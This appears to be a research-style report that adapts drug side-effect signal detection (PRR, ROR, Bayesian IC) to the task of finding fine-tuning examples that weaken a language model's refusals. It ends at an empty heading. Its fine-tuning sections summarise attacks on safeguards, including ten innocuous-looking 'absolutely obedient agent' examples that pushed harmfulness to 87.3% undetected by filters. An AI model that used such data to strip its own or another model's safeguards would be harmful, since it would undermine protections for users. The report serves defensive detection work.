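# Drug-safety signal detection as a model for finding fine-tuning examples that weaken a language model's refusals

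## Side-effect reports, fine-tuning data and the problem they share

In drug safety, signal detection is the search for unknown side effects in large collections of reports about medicines already on the market. Regulators count how often each medicine and each medical event occur in the same report, then compare that count with the number their separate frequencies would predict if the two were unrelated. When a pair occurs together more often than predicted, statisticians call the pattern disproportionality. Regulators pass the pairs that stand out to human reviewers.

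Developers of language models and drug regulators face a similar problem. After a developer further trains a model on everyday questions and answers, the model may refuse harmful requests less often than before. Some of the training examples may have done more of the damage than others, but they aren't labeled, and reading them may not help because their text can look harmless. A regulator may have millions of side-effect reports in which one drug among thousands is causing a rare injury, and no report is labeled to show which drug it is.

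No published study appears to have applied the ratios used in drug-safety signal detection to fine-tuning data. The case for doing so is therefore an analogy that depends on how closely fine-tuning examples resemble side-effect reports.

### Spontaneous reports

Signal detection relies on spontaneous reports, which patients, doctors, pharmacists and manufacturers file voluntarily when they suspect that a drug has caused a side effect. Regulators need these reports because clinical trials are too small, too short and too narrow to find every side effect (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026, *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*). For example, a reaction that affects one patient in 20,000 will most likely not occur in a trial of 3,000 people.

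The largest collection is VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains for the World Health Organization. It held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which held 26.3 million. The agency moved the data to a new platform on 11 March 2026, but the research literature mostly uses the name FAERS. EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, holds over 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). One case can produce several reports as follow-up information arrives.

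These totals overlap. Panajotovikj and Mestres matched reports by their contents and found that VigiBase contained more than half of FAERS, so pooling the two without removing duplicates counts many patients twice. Across VigiBase, FAERS and two smaller databases, they found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 terms for medical events. That makes about 208 million possible drug-event pairs, most of which never occur in any report. People can't check that many pairs by hand, so they use statistics to shorten the list.

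The shortened list still needs a lot of human review, which most potential signals do not pass. In 2025 staff at the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, including some from the scientific literature and other sources outside the database. The EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, of which the agency had validated 33 and the member states 27.

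The FDA warns users of its side-effect data that nobody has verified the reports, that many are duplicates or incomplete, and that the patient's illness or another drug may have caused the reported event. It adds that the reports cannot show how often an event occurs among people who take a drug.

### The two-by-two table

The simplest methods reduce the database to four numbers for each pair of drug and event. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lays them out as follows.

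| | Reports that mention event Y | Reports that do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports on drug X** | a | b |
| **Reports on every other drug** | c | d |

Cell a is the observed count, the number of reports that mention both the drug and the event. The expected count is the number of co-occurrences one would predict if the two were unrelated. To find it, one multiplies the drug's total, a + b, by the event's total, a + c, and divides by the number of reports in the whole database:

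expected count = (a + b) × (a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 200 concern drug X. Liver failure appears in 10 of those 200 reports and in 998 of the 99,800 reports on other drugs. The expected count for drug X is 200 × 1,008 / 100,000, or about 2, but the observed count is 10. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of drug X's reports that mention liver failure (5%) divided by the same share for other drugs (1%), which gives 5.

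A result like this is a signal, a statistical flag that needs human review and does not by itself show causation. Cutroneo and colleagues use the term more narrowly. They call the statistical result alone a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and reserve "signal" for a suspicion with enough evidence to justify further checks. They also object to papers that treat the statistical result as a measure of risk, because it reflects how people report side effects, not how often patients are harmed.

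The expected count in this table comes from reports on other drugs, although most readers would assume it came from the frequency of liver failure in the population. To use the population rate, a regulator would need to know how many people took drug X, and the database does not contain that number. It also has no records of people who took the drug and stayed well, or of people who took nothing. Raw counts do not solve this problem. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* points out that popular products collect more reports because they have more users. The method therefore takes its reference, the data used to calculate the expected count, from inside the database. Tan and colleagues describe the pooled reports on other drugs as the best proxy available there.

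If twice as many people start taking drug X, cells a and b both double and the share stays at 5%. The share also stays the same if doctors report only a tenth of the drug's side effects, as long as they underreport all of them equally. It becomes distorted when reporting changes for one event alone. For example, a newspaper story about liver failure can raise cell a without changing b. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists media coverage and legal cases among the influences that distort reporting. The comparison with other drugs can also mislead, because if many of them damage the liver too, cell c is high and drug X looks ordinary.

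### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

An aligned model is a language model already trained to refuse harmful requests, taken as it is before further training. Fine-tuning is that further training, on a smaller collection of examples chosen for some purpose such as tutoring or customer service. Each example consists of a prompt and a target answer, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters so that the target answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change Δθ that minimises

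Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the aligned model's parameters, sᵢ for the standing instructions in example i, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the target answer. The sum runs over all the examples, and one change to the parameters has to serve them all.

To measure the effect on refusals, researchers give the model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The name comes from studies of deliberate attacks, but the measure also applies when nobody intended any harm.

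Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. They had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. This report uses their "harmfulness rate", the share of responses that scored 5, as the ASR. They then fine-tuned two aligned models of the time for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of general instructions and answers.

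| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 18 fully harmful responses before training on Alpaca and 105 after. Each model's starting rate differs slightly between datasets because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the experimenters kept the same before and after training. A judge with a different threshold would have produced different percentages, so ASRs from different studies are not directly comparable.

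Both models are long out of date, and the result matters now mainly because it brought the problem to wide attention. The problem has persisted, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as mathematics tutoring weakens a model's safeguards.

Two further experiments by Qi and colleagues show why a developer might want to find the responsible examples. In one, they mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data before training GPT-3.5 Turbo. This lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the original 5.5%, and going from 500 added refusals to 1,000 brought no further improvement. In the other, they wrote ten examples with no toxic content that taught the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent". After ten passes over these examples, GPT-3.5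 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from zero to 87.3%. Neither the content filters they tried nor their GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten, so a filter for harmful content can pass data that makes a model much more harmful. A human reader would probably have found these examples odd, which is less likely with a recipe or a sum from an ordinary collection.

The goal is to find safety-degrading examples, meaning training examples that make the model refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, whatever their text looks like.

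### The missing event column

A side-effect report records a drug and an event in the same patient, so a regulator can fill all four cells of the table. A training example, which consists of a prompt and a target answer, records only the equivalent of the drug. The event, the loss of refusals, appears later and in the model as a whole. The 105 harmful responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave after training on Alpaca can't be linked to any particular example in Alpaca. The nearest medical equivalent would be a list of every prescription in a country and a single figure for the decline in the whole population's health.

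More detailed testing does not solve this problem. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals unevenly, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning among the worst categories. A developer could treat each category as a separate event, much as regulators separate liver failure from rashes. That would give 11 scores for the whole model instead of one, but the developer still couldn't tell from them which training examples to suspect.

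Side-effect reports pair drugs with events, but they don't tell a regulator how many people took each drug. A developer knows the exposure exactly, because the training file lists every example the model saw, but has no reported events to match to those examples. The quality of the data partly makes up for this, since a training file is not distorted by under-reporting or news coverage. A developer can also repeat an experiment on a model, which a regulator cannot do on a patient.

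Repeated fine-tuning could in principle fill in the missing column. One would remove a single example, fine-tune the aligned model again, test it on the harmful requests and record the difference. For 50,000 examples, that means 50,000 more training runs, and the effect of one example would usually be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. Removing examples in groups takes fewer runs, but somebody must first decide which examples belong together.

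The result would also hold only for one way of training. Using the same Alpaca data, Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. Whether an example degrades safety depends on the model and the training settings, much as a drug's harm depends on the patient and the dose.

A more basic doubt is whether specific examples are responsible at all. The damage could come from a few hundred unusual examples or from a tiny contribution by every one, and experiments on whole collections cannot show which. Qi and colleagues also leave the mechanism open. The model may be forgetting its earlier training, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict.

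Springer and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to weaken a model's safeguards even when the data are well chosen. In their account, the safeguards depend on a small set of directions in the model's parameter space. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task hardly moves the parameters along those directions at first, but the curvature of the training objective gradually bends the path of training towards them. Under their assumptions, movement along these directions grows at least with the square of training time early on. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and therefore at least with the fourth power of time, so doubling the training time would multiply this minimum damage by sixteen. They conclude that selecting better data cannot repair the weakness.

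If they are right, a score computed for each example at the start of training could miss most of the harm. However, their conclusion about data seems too strong. The formula for the damage includes a term for how strongly the fine-tuning task couples to the sensitive directions, and that term can differ between datasets. Two datasets could then do very different amounts of damage in the same training time, so selecting data could still help. Experiments that train on chosen subsets could test whether single examples differ enough to be worth looking for.

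Anyone applying the two-by-two table to fine-tuning data must therefore fill in the event column before counting anything, for instance by using the aligned model to estimate each example's effect.

### What "without labels" means

In this report, "without labels" means that no training example comes with a judgement on whether it degrades safety. The definition is narrow because few methods work with no prior knowledge at all. It excludes classifiers trained on thousands of examples already sorted into damaging and harmless.

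A method within this scope may still use an aligned model, whose training contains a great deal of human judgement about what to refuse. It may also compare the unlabelled training examples with anchor examples, a small set of known harmful answers or refusals. Ten harmful questions with their answers are examples of harm, but they don't identify which recipe or arithmetic problem in a collection of 50,000 will weaken the model's refusals.

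Drug-safety data contain slightly more information than fine-tuning data. A spontaneous report does not establish that the drug caused the event, but someone suspected that it did, and FAERS records which of the patient's medicines was the primary suspect. That suspicion is a weak label, and training examples have no equivalent.

The definition covers only the search. To find out whether the flagged examples weakened the model's refusals, a developer still has to train the model with and without them and count the refusals.

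## The proportional reporting ratio in the UK Yellow Card database

If a developer could fill in the event column for fine-tuning data, they would next have to decide which pairs a person should review. UK regulators needed a rule for making this kind of decision about side-effect reports. The UK set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, to collect these reports, and its staff traditionally read every new one. That became impractical as the number of reports grew. The scheme now receives over 1,000 a week, according to *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*, a presentation by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme.

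Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed using the PRR to choose which drug-reaction pairs people should review first. All three worked at the Medicines Control Agency, then the UK drug regulator, and they developed and tested the method on Yellow Card data.

### Rifabutin and uveitis

With the cells of the two-by-two table labelled as before, the ratio is

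PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

A well-known example concerns rifabutin, an antibiotic, and uveitis, an inflammation of the eye that can cause pain, redness and loss of vision. In 1994 CDC, the US public health agency, reported that uveitis had occurred in several trials of rifabutin against *Mycobacterium avium* complex, a group of bacteria. Grieve, in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, gives these counts:

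| | Uveitis | All other events |
|---|---|---|
| **Rifabutin** | 41 | 14 |
| **All other drugs** | 754 | 591,958 |

Uveitis makes up 41 of the 55 rifabutin reports (74.5%) and 754 of the 592,712 reports on other drugs (0.127%). Dividing the first share by the second gives a PRR of 586. If rifabutin and uveitis were unrelated, the expected number of uveitis reports for rifabutin would be 0.07.

Because a PRR comes from a limited number of reports, some of its size may be due to chance. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes how to calculate a 95% confidence interval in its draft *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006). One first finds s, the standard deviation of the ratio's natural logarithm:

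s = √[1/a + 1/c − 1/(a + b) − 1/(c + d)]

The interval runs from PRR / e^(1.96s) to PRR × e^(1.96s). For rifabutin, s is 0.087, so dividing and multiplying 586 by about 1.19 gives an interval from 494 to 695. When the event makes up only a small share of the drug's reports, 1/a is usually by far the largest term, so the interval's width depends mostly on the number of reports in cell a.

The chi-squared statistic measures how far the four counts lie from those one would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. With N for the total number of reports, it is

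χ² = (ad − bc)² × N / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For rifabutin this comes to 22,740. Grieve describes the test as including a continuity correction, a small adjustment made because counts are whole numbers, but 22,740 is the uncorrected value. The correction lowers it to about 22,190, which makes no difference for a result this extreme.

Both calculations treat the entries in the table as independent. One patient's report may list several reactions, and counting each reaction separately would make the interval too narrow. EMA therefore counts cases, and each case falls in only one cell.

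Even a PRR of 586 can't show whether uveitis resulted from combining rifabutin with another drug. Many of the trial participants who developed uveitis were also taking clarithromycin or fluconazole, and a table with one row for rifabutin doesn't separate such patients from those who took rifabutin without them.

### The three thresholds

Evans and colleagues called a pair a signal only if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Each of the invented pairs below meets two of these criteria and fails the third.

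| Reports of the event with the drug | Share of the drug's reports | Share of other drugs' reports | PRR | Chi-squared | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 97 | Three cases |
| 240 of 20,000 | 1.2% | 1% | 1.2 | 8 | PRR of 2 |
| 3 of 100 | 3% | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5 | Chi-squared of 4 |

The minimum number of cases prevents a single report of a rare event from becoming a signal. Grieve points out that one report where 0.01 was expected gives the same ratio as 100 reports where one was expected, although the second result is far more reliable. The chi-squared test does not solve this problem, because it can't be interpreted in the usual way when expected counts are very small.

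The minimum PRR excludes small differences, even if they are probably not due to chance. In a large database, even a slight excess can produce a high chi-squared, and slight excesses often come from differences in who takes a drug or who reports on it. The minimum chi-squared excludes large ratios that could easily be due to chance. When there is no association and the counts are reasonably large, a chi-squared of 4 or more occurs a little less than 5% of the time.

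These values are conventions. EMA adopted them in 2006 but noted that no "gold standard" existed for setting them. It also allowed a simpler rule that required three cases and a confidence interval with a lower bound of at least 1. The drug with 240 reports has an interval from 1.06 to 1.36, so it is a signal under the simpler rule but not under the original one.

### What the 481 signals showed

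Evans and colleagues tested the method retrospectively on the 15 newly marketed UK drugs with the most side-effect reports. They found 481 signals that met the criteria in 1996–8, an average of 32 per drug. Of these, 70% were known adverse reactions and 13% were probably related to the disease being treated, as reports of breathlessness might be for an asthma drug. The remaining 17% needed further evaluation.

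The known reactions are evidence that the method can find real side effects. They may also make it look better than it is, since doctors may be more likely to report a reaction they have already read about. The 17% were unresolved, and the figure does not show how many turned out to be real.

The percentages describe what reviewers found when they examined the flags. They don't show how many real reactions the method missed. Calculating that requires knowing how many reactions the 15 drugs caused in total, including those that never met the criteria. The 481 signals and their percentages would be the same whether the drugs had 400 known reactions or 1,500, but finding 337 would mean missing about one in six in the first case and more than three-quarters in the second.

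EMA's later study, *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), did count the reactions that the PRR missed. Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues took 191 products and listed the adverse reactions that regulators had added to the product information between September 2003 and March 2007, of which 405 were medically important. They then applied the PRR to the older reports, using the simpler rule, to see when each reaction would first have become a signal.

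| Result for the 405 important reactions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PRR gave a signal before regulators raised the issue | 217 | 53.6% |
| PRR gave a signal only afterwards | 79 | 19.6% |
| PRR gave no signal during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

When the PRR detected a reaction first, it did so an average of 2.45 years earlier. The method produced 1,561 signals that needed assessment, or 7.2 for every reaction it caught early. EMA concluded that regulators should use the statistics alongside their established methods, not in place of them. The study could count only reactions that regulators eventually recognised, so the 405 do not include any that both the PRR and the regulators missed.

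A developer screening fine-tuning data would find it harder than a drug regulator would to count what a method missed. Regulators can check a method against hundreds of reactions listed in the product information, but no comparable list exists of ordinary training examples that weaken refusals. Retraining a model without the flagged examples would not show how many safety-degrading examples the method had missed.

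### When one report changes the result

Suppose an event appears in 1,000 of 100,000 reports on other drugs, and in 2 of 80 reports on a new drug. The table shows what happens as two more reports of the event arrive.

| Reports of the event | All reports on the drug | PRR | 95% interval | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 2.5 | 0.6 to 9.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 81 | 3.7 | 1.2 to 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 82 | 4.9 | 1.9 to 12.7 | 12.4 |

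The third report raises the PRR by almost half and, without the continuity correction, turns the pair into a signal. If there had been 200 reports of the event among 8,000, one more would have raised the PRR only from 2.50 to 2.51. The continuity correction hardly mattered for rifabutin, but here it lowers the chi-squared for three reports from 6.0 to about 3.5, which is below the threshold.

The extra report may be a duplicate, since a doctor and a manufacturer can both report the same case. European Medicines Agency staff assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025, and a single duplicate they missed could be enough to create a signal.

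The PRR also cannot be calculated when no other drug has a report of the event, because its denominator is then zero. In 2006 EudraVigilance handled this by setting the ratio to an arbitrary 99.9. Several regulators now prefer shrinkage methods, which pull ratios based on little data towards "no association".

### False flags among thousands of pairs

Small counts produce more false signals when a regulator screens many pairs at once. Suppose it screens 10,000 pairs like the one above, each with 80 reports on the drug and a 1% chance that any given report mentions the event, and none of the drugs causes its event. Each pair will have 0.8 reports of the event on average. About 4.7% of the pairs will have three or more by chance, and those pairs will meet all three criteria if the regulator leaves out the continuity correction. The regulator would then have about 470 false signals to review.

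Raising the minimum number of cases to four would cut the false signals to about 90 of the 10,000 pairs, and raising it to five would cut them to about 13. For rarer events, the original minimum of three already removes nearly all false signals. If each pair had an expected count of 0.1, a single report would give a PRR of about 10 and a chi-squared of about 8. Without a minimum number of cases, about 950 of 10,000 pairs would be false signals, but requiring three cases would leave only one or two.

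The underlying problem is multiple testing, where a result that would be surprising in one test becomes routine in thousands. Tan and colleagues note that the PRR treats each pair separately and relies on approximations to measure its uncertainty, which can inflate the false discovery rate, the share of signals that are false. Some versions adjust for this. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which uses Japanese reports, keeps the three original criteria and adds the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as a fourth.

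That procedure starts from the p-value of each pair, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no association. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k / m, where k is its rank. That pair and every pair ranked above it pass. If 100 of 10,000 pairs pass, the hundredth p-value must be 0.0005 or less, which corresponds to a chi-squared of about 12 or more, instead of 4. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected false discovery rate to 5% or less.

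The correction accounts only for chance, not for duplicate reports, news coverage or a badly chosen group of comparison drugs. It also makes weak but real associations harder to find. A developer who sorted training examples into thousands of small groups and compared each with the rest would face the same trade-off.

### The reporting odds ratio and current practice

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses the same four cells but compares odds instead of shares:

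ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc

The confidence interval for the ROR uses √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) in place of s, as *Ulcerative colitis reporting across medications* sets out. The ROR and PRR are close when an event makes up a small share of a drug's reports. In the previous section's liver-failure example, the PRR is 5 and the ROR is 5.2. The two ratios differ more when the event makes up most of the drug's reports. Rifabutin has a PRR of 586 but an ROR of about 2,300, because uveitis accounts for three-quarters of its reports. Both ratios come from the same 41 cases, so the higher ROR is not stronger evidence.

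EudraVigilance has since switched from the PRR to the ROR. *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) explains that thresholds affect performance more than the choice of ratio, and that with suitable thresholds the ROR can approximate the other methods. EMA could therefore choose a ratio for its ease of use and interpretation. Its rule requires the lower bound of the ROR's confidence interval to be above 1, with at least three cases for drugs under additional monitoring and at least five for other drugs.

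Candore reports the rule's sensitivity, the share of known reactions it finds, and its precision, the share of flagged pairs that match a known reaction.

| Minimum number of cases | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 35.6% | 15.3% |

Raising the minimum number of reports from three to five makes the rule miss about one in eight of the reactions it would otherwise find, but reviewers look at six or seven flagged pairs for each known reaction instead of nine. To reduce false flags, EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends this change over raising the threshold for the lower bound above 1, which could hide side effects that increase a risk only modestly.

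The precision of 11% to 15% is not directly comparable with the 70% of signals that Evans and colleagues found to be known reactions, because the two evaluations used different drugs and different ways of deciding what was known. The age of the drugs may explain part of the gap, since Evans and colleagues studied only new drugs and Candore found that precision falls the longer a drug has been on the market. EMA advises using such figures mainly to compare methods on the same database at the same time.

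EMA staff also examine reports of fatal events and of certain serious conditions that medicines often cause, whether or not the ROR is high. Candore presented the combined system as an improvement on its predecessor. The number of highlighted pairs fell from 134,396 to 74,707, while the number of validated signals rose from three to seven. The workload clearly fell, but seven signals are too few to establish that the new system finds more.

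By the end of 2025, European Medicines Agency staff had closed without validation 74.4% of the potential signals they reviewed that year. Of all the potential signals reviewed, 68% came from screening EudraVigilance.

The MHRA no longer uses the PRR for routine screening of Yellow Card reports. Like the FDA, it now uses the empirical Bayes geometric mean, a version of the observed-to-expected ratio with shrinkage. For serious events with established medicines, the MHRA requires a ratio of at least 2.5 and a lower bound of at least 1.8, and it has kept the minimum of three cases. Its statistical filters remove about 85% of drug-event pairs, but reports of deaths and of reactions in children go to reviewers under separate rules.

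## Bayesian confidence propagation in the WHO database

The PRR is least reliable for drug-reaction pairs with only a few reports, and in a large database most pairs have only a few. *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data* (Norén, 2005) describes the World Health Organization's collection when it held over 3.5 million reports. Around 600,000 pairs appeared in at least one report. The median pair had two reports, and only 15% of pairs had more than ten.

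Since 1998, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre has screened this database with a method designed for small counts. The database then held nearly two million reports from 47 countries and was growing by about 35,000 a quarter, and a panel of experts searched it for new signals. In *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, Bate, Lindquist, Edwards and colleagues (1998) proposed an automated search to help the panel. Their Bayesian confidence propagation neural network (BCPNN) estimates how far the number of reports for a drug-reaction pair exceeds the expected number, but keeps the estimate close to "no association" until enough reports have accumulated.

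### A neural network made of counts

Despite its name, the BCPNN is far simpler than a modern deep network, which learns billions of parameters through repeated small adjustments. Each node stands for something a report may mention, such as captopril or coughing. Each connection has a weight, calculated directly from counts, that measures how strongly two of these things are associated.

One can obtain the network by rewriting Bayes' rule, as Orre's thesis *On Data Mining and Classification Using a Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network* points out. Suppose a report mentions x₁ and x₂, and one wants the probability that it also mentions reaction y. If x₁ and x₂ are independent of each other, both in the whole database and among reports of y, then

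log P(y | x₁, x₂) = log P(y) + log {P(x₁, y) / [P(x₁)P(y)]} + log {P(x₂, y) / [P(x₂)P(y)]}

The node for y starts from a baseline, log P(y), and adds one weight for each item on the report. Researchers have used such networks to classify cases and to find groups of reactions that occur together. Screening drug-reaction pairs requires only the weights, so Norén drops the network from the name and calls the method "IC analysis".

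### The information component

The weight between a drug x and an event y is the information component (IC):

IC = log₂ {P(x, y) / [P(x)P(y)]}

Here P(x, y) is the probability that a report mentions both, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities that it mentions each. An IC of 0 means the pair occurs as often as it would if the two were unrelated. Each unit doubles the ratio, so an IC of 1 means the pair occurs twice as often as expected, 3 means eight times as often, and −1 means half as often. Information theorists call the same quantity pointwise mutual information, and linguists use it to find words that tend to occur together.

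Replacing the probabilities with shares of the database gives log₂(O/E), where O is the observed count and E the expected count. In the earlier liver-failure example, O is 10 and E is about 2.02, so O/E is 4.96 and the IC before any adjustment is 2.3. The PRR for the same data is 5, slightly higher than O/E, because the PRR compares the drug with all other drugs, while O/E compares it with the whole database, including the drug's own reports.

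This difference can be large for a very common drug. Suppose one drug accounts for half of all reports, and an event appears in 10% of its reports and 1% of the others. The PRR is 10, but the event appears in 5.5% of all reports, so the observed-to-expected ratio is only 1.8. Norén also notes that an event found in half of all reports can never have a ratio above 2. Neither problem matters much in a database with thousands of drugs and reactions, but both could affect a fine-tuning collection sorted into a few large groups.

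### Half an imaginary report

Bayesian statistics begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before one looks at the data. Combining it with the data gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards.

The prior in Norén's version of the method assumes that the drug and the event are unrelated. It has the same effect as adding an imaginary batch of reports to the database. In this batch the drug and the event are each as common as in the real data, and they occur together 0.5 times, which is exactly the number expected by chance. The batch therefore adds 0.5 to the observed count and 0.5 to the expected count:

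IC ≈ log₂ [(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

Recent drug-safety studies such as *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* use this simplified form. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate have since proposed a shrinkage transformation of this kind for any observed-to-expected ratio.

Suppose a database contains three reports of a pair when 0.1 would be expected. The raw ratio is 3 / 0.1 = 30. The adjustment, a simple form of shrinkage, reduces it to 3.5 / 0.6, or about 5.8, which gives an IC of 2.5. With 300 reports where 10 would be expected, the raw ratio is again 30, but the adjusted ratio is 300.5 / 10.5, or 28.6, and the IC is 4.8.

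The 1998 version shrank small counts more strongly. The formula Tan and colleagues give for it is roughly (O + 1) / (E + 1), which would reduce the three reports' ratio from 30 to 3.6. Norén halved the prior's weight to reflect how uncertain one should be about a pair before seeing any reports. The best weight depends on the database, and Norén suggests that a smaller weight may suit smaller databases.

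The amount of shrinkage depends heavily on the expected count, so it can be large even for a well-supported pair. Rifabutin and uveitis had 41 reports where 0.07 were expected, and shrinkage reduced the raw ratio of about 556 to 72. Both ratios clearly show an association, but 72 understates its strength in the data. The IC is therefore better for deciding which pairs to review than for measuring the strength of associations with very rare events.

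### The lower credibility limit

A 95% credibility interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the prior. The screening rule flags a pair when the lower end of this interval for the IC is above zero. The probability that the pair occurs more often than expected is then at least 97.5%, provided that the statistical model is right. The atropine study gives an approximate formula for the lower limit:

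IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3 / (O + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (O + 0.5)^1.5

For three reports where 0.1 were expected, the lower limit is 2.54 − 1.76 − 0.31, or about 0.5. The rule flags the pair, but the interval extends down to a ratio of only 1.4. The table compares it with other invented pairs that have the same raw ratio.

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio | IC | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
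| 1 | 0.033 | 30 | 2.8 | 1.5 | −2.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 20.3 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 10 | 30 | 28.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

One or two reports can never produce a flag under this formula, because the lower limit for two reports would be about −0.3 even if the expected count were zero. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression of neuroleptic malignant syndrome* gives this property as a reason for choosing 0.5 in a related measure for pairs of drugs. The atropine study also requires at least three reports, which the formula already guarantees.

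An ordinary confidence interval protects less well than the IC against flagging a drug because of a single report. Norén describes a new drug with only two reports, one of which mentions a common reaction that appears on 100,000 reports in the database. The expected number of reports with both the drug and the reaction is 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the logarithm of the odds ratio runs from 0.60 to 6.14, so a rule that required only a lower bound above zero would flag the drug. The lower limit of the IC is about −2.4, so the same rule applied to the IC would not.

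The IC rule needs more reports to flag a pair when the expected count is higher. Three are enough if the expected count is below about 0.33, but a pair with an expected count of 5 needs 11. In the previous section's example, where 0.8 reports were expected, the third report met the PRR criteria. The IC rule needs a fourth, which puts the lower limit barely above zero. For these pairs, the rule therefore produces about as many false signals as the PRR with a minimum of four cases. Van Puijenbroek, Bate and Leufkens found that the measures were broadly comparable once a pair had four or more cases. The choice of measure therefore matters most for pairs with the fewest reports.

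The lower limit is also hardest to calculate for pairs with few reports. The 1998 method assumed that the posterior distribution of the IC was normal, or bell-shaped, which is a poor approximation for small counts. Norén compared this method with simulations for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. With three reports, the old lower limit was off by an average of 0.52, or a factor of 1.4 in the ratio. Norén's new formula, which is similar to the one above but more detailed, had an average error of 0.06.

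The correction changed few decisions. In a scan of the whole database, the old and new versions gave different results for about 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 observed pairs. In 84 pairs that only the new version flagged, the drug had three reports in total, all of the same reaction. Some of these might be early warnings about recently marketed drugs.

### Captopril, digoxin and 1,004 combinations

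Bate and colleagues first applied the method to old data to see when it would have flagged a known side effect. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, can cause a cough. This side effect has been well known to doctors since 1986, according to Norén, but the method would have flagged it in 1981. Norén's revised version would have flagged it in the same quarter as the original.

They also tested pairs that might produce false signals. Digoxin is a widely used heart drug, and a common drug will share many reports with common reactions even if it doesn't cause them. The method did not flag digoxin with acne or rash. To see why, suppose 10,000 reports mention a drug and 5% of all reports mention rash. One would expect 500 reports to mention both. If the database contains only 300, the IC is −0.7, even though a reviewer reading those 300 reports might suspect the drug.

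These examples show that the method can behave as intended. They can't show how often it does, because the researchers chose them knowing the answers. The results of a routine quarterly update give a better idea of the work it creates:

| Combinations in one quarterly update | Number |
|---|---|
| Reached the 97.5% level | 1,004 |
| Of these, involved potentially serious reactions | 307 |
| Of these, involved new drugs | 53 |
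| Of these, absent from the reference works checked | 12 |

The reference works were the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, *Martindale's Extra Pharmacopoeia* and the online version of *Reactions Weekly*. Bate and colleagues did not establish that the drug caused the reaction in any of the 12 combinations, but 12 is few enough for experts to investigate. Most of the reduction from 1,004 came from assessing seriousness, novelty and existing knowledge, which the IC does not measure. These assessments matter because about 81,000 pairs, or 13% of those observed, had a lower limit above zero in the later scan of the whole database.

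The method has also found previously unknown side effects. *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007) lists two signals that were detected by routine screening and later became established. One linked topiramate, an epilepsy drug, to glaucoma, and the other linked SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, to withdrawal symptoms in newborns.

### Checking the flags against later reference books

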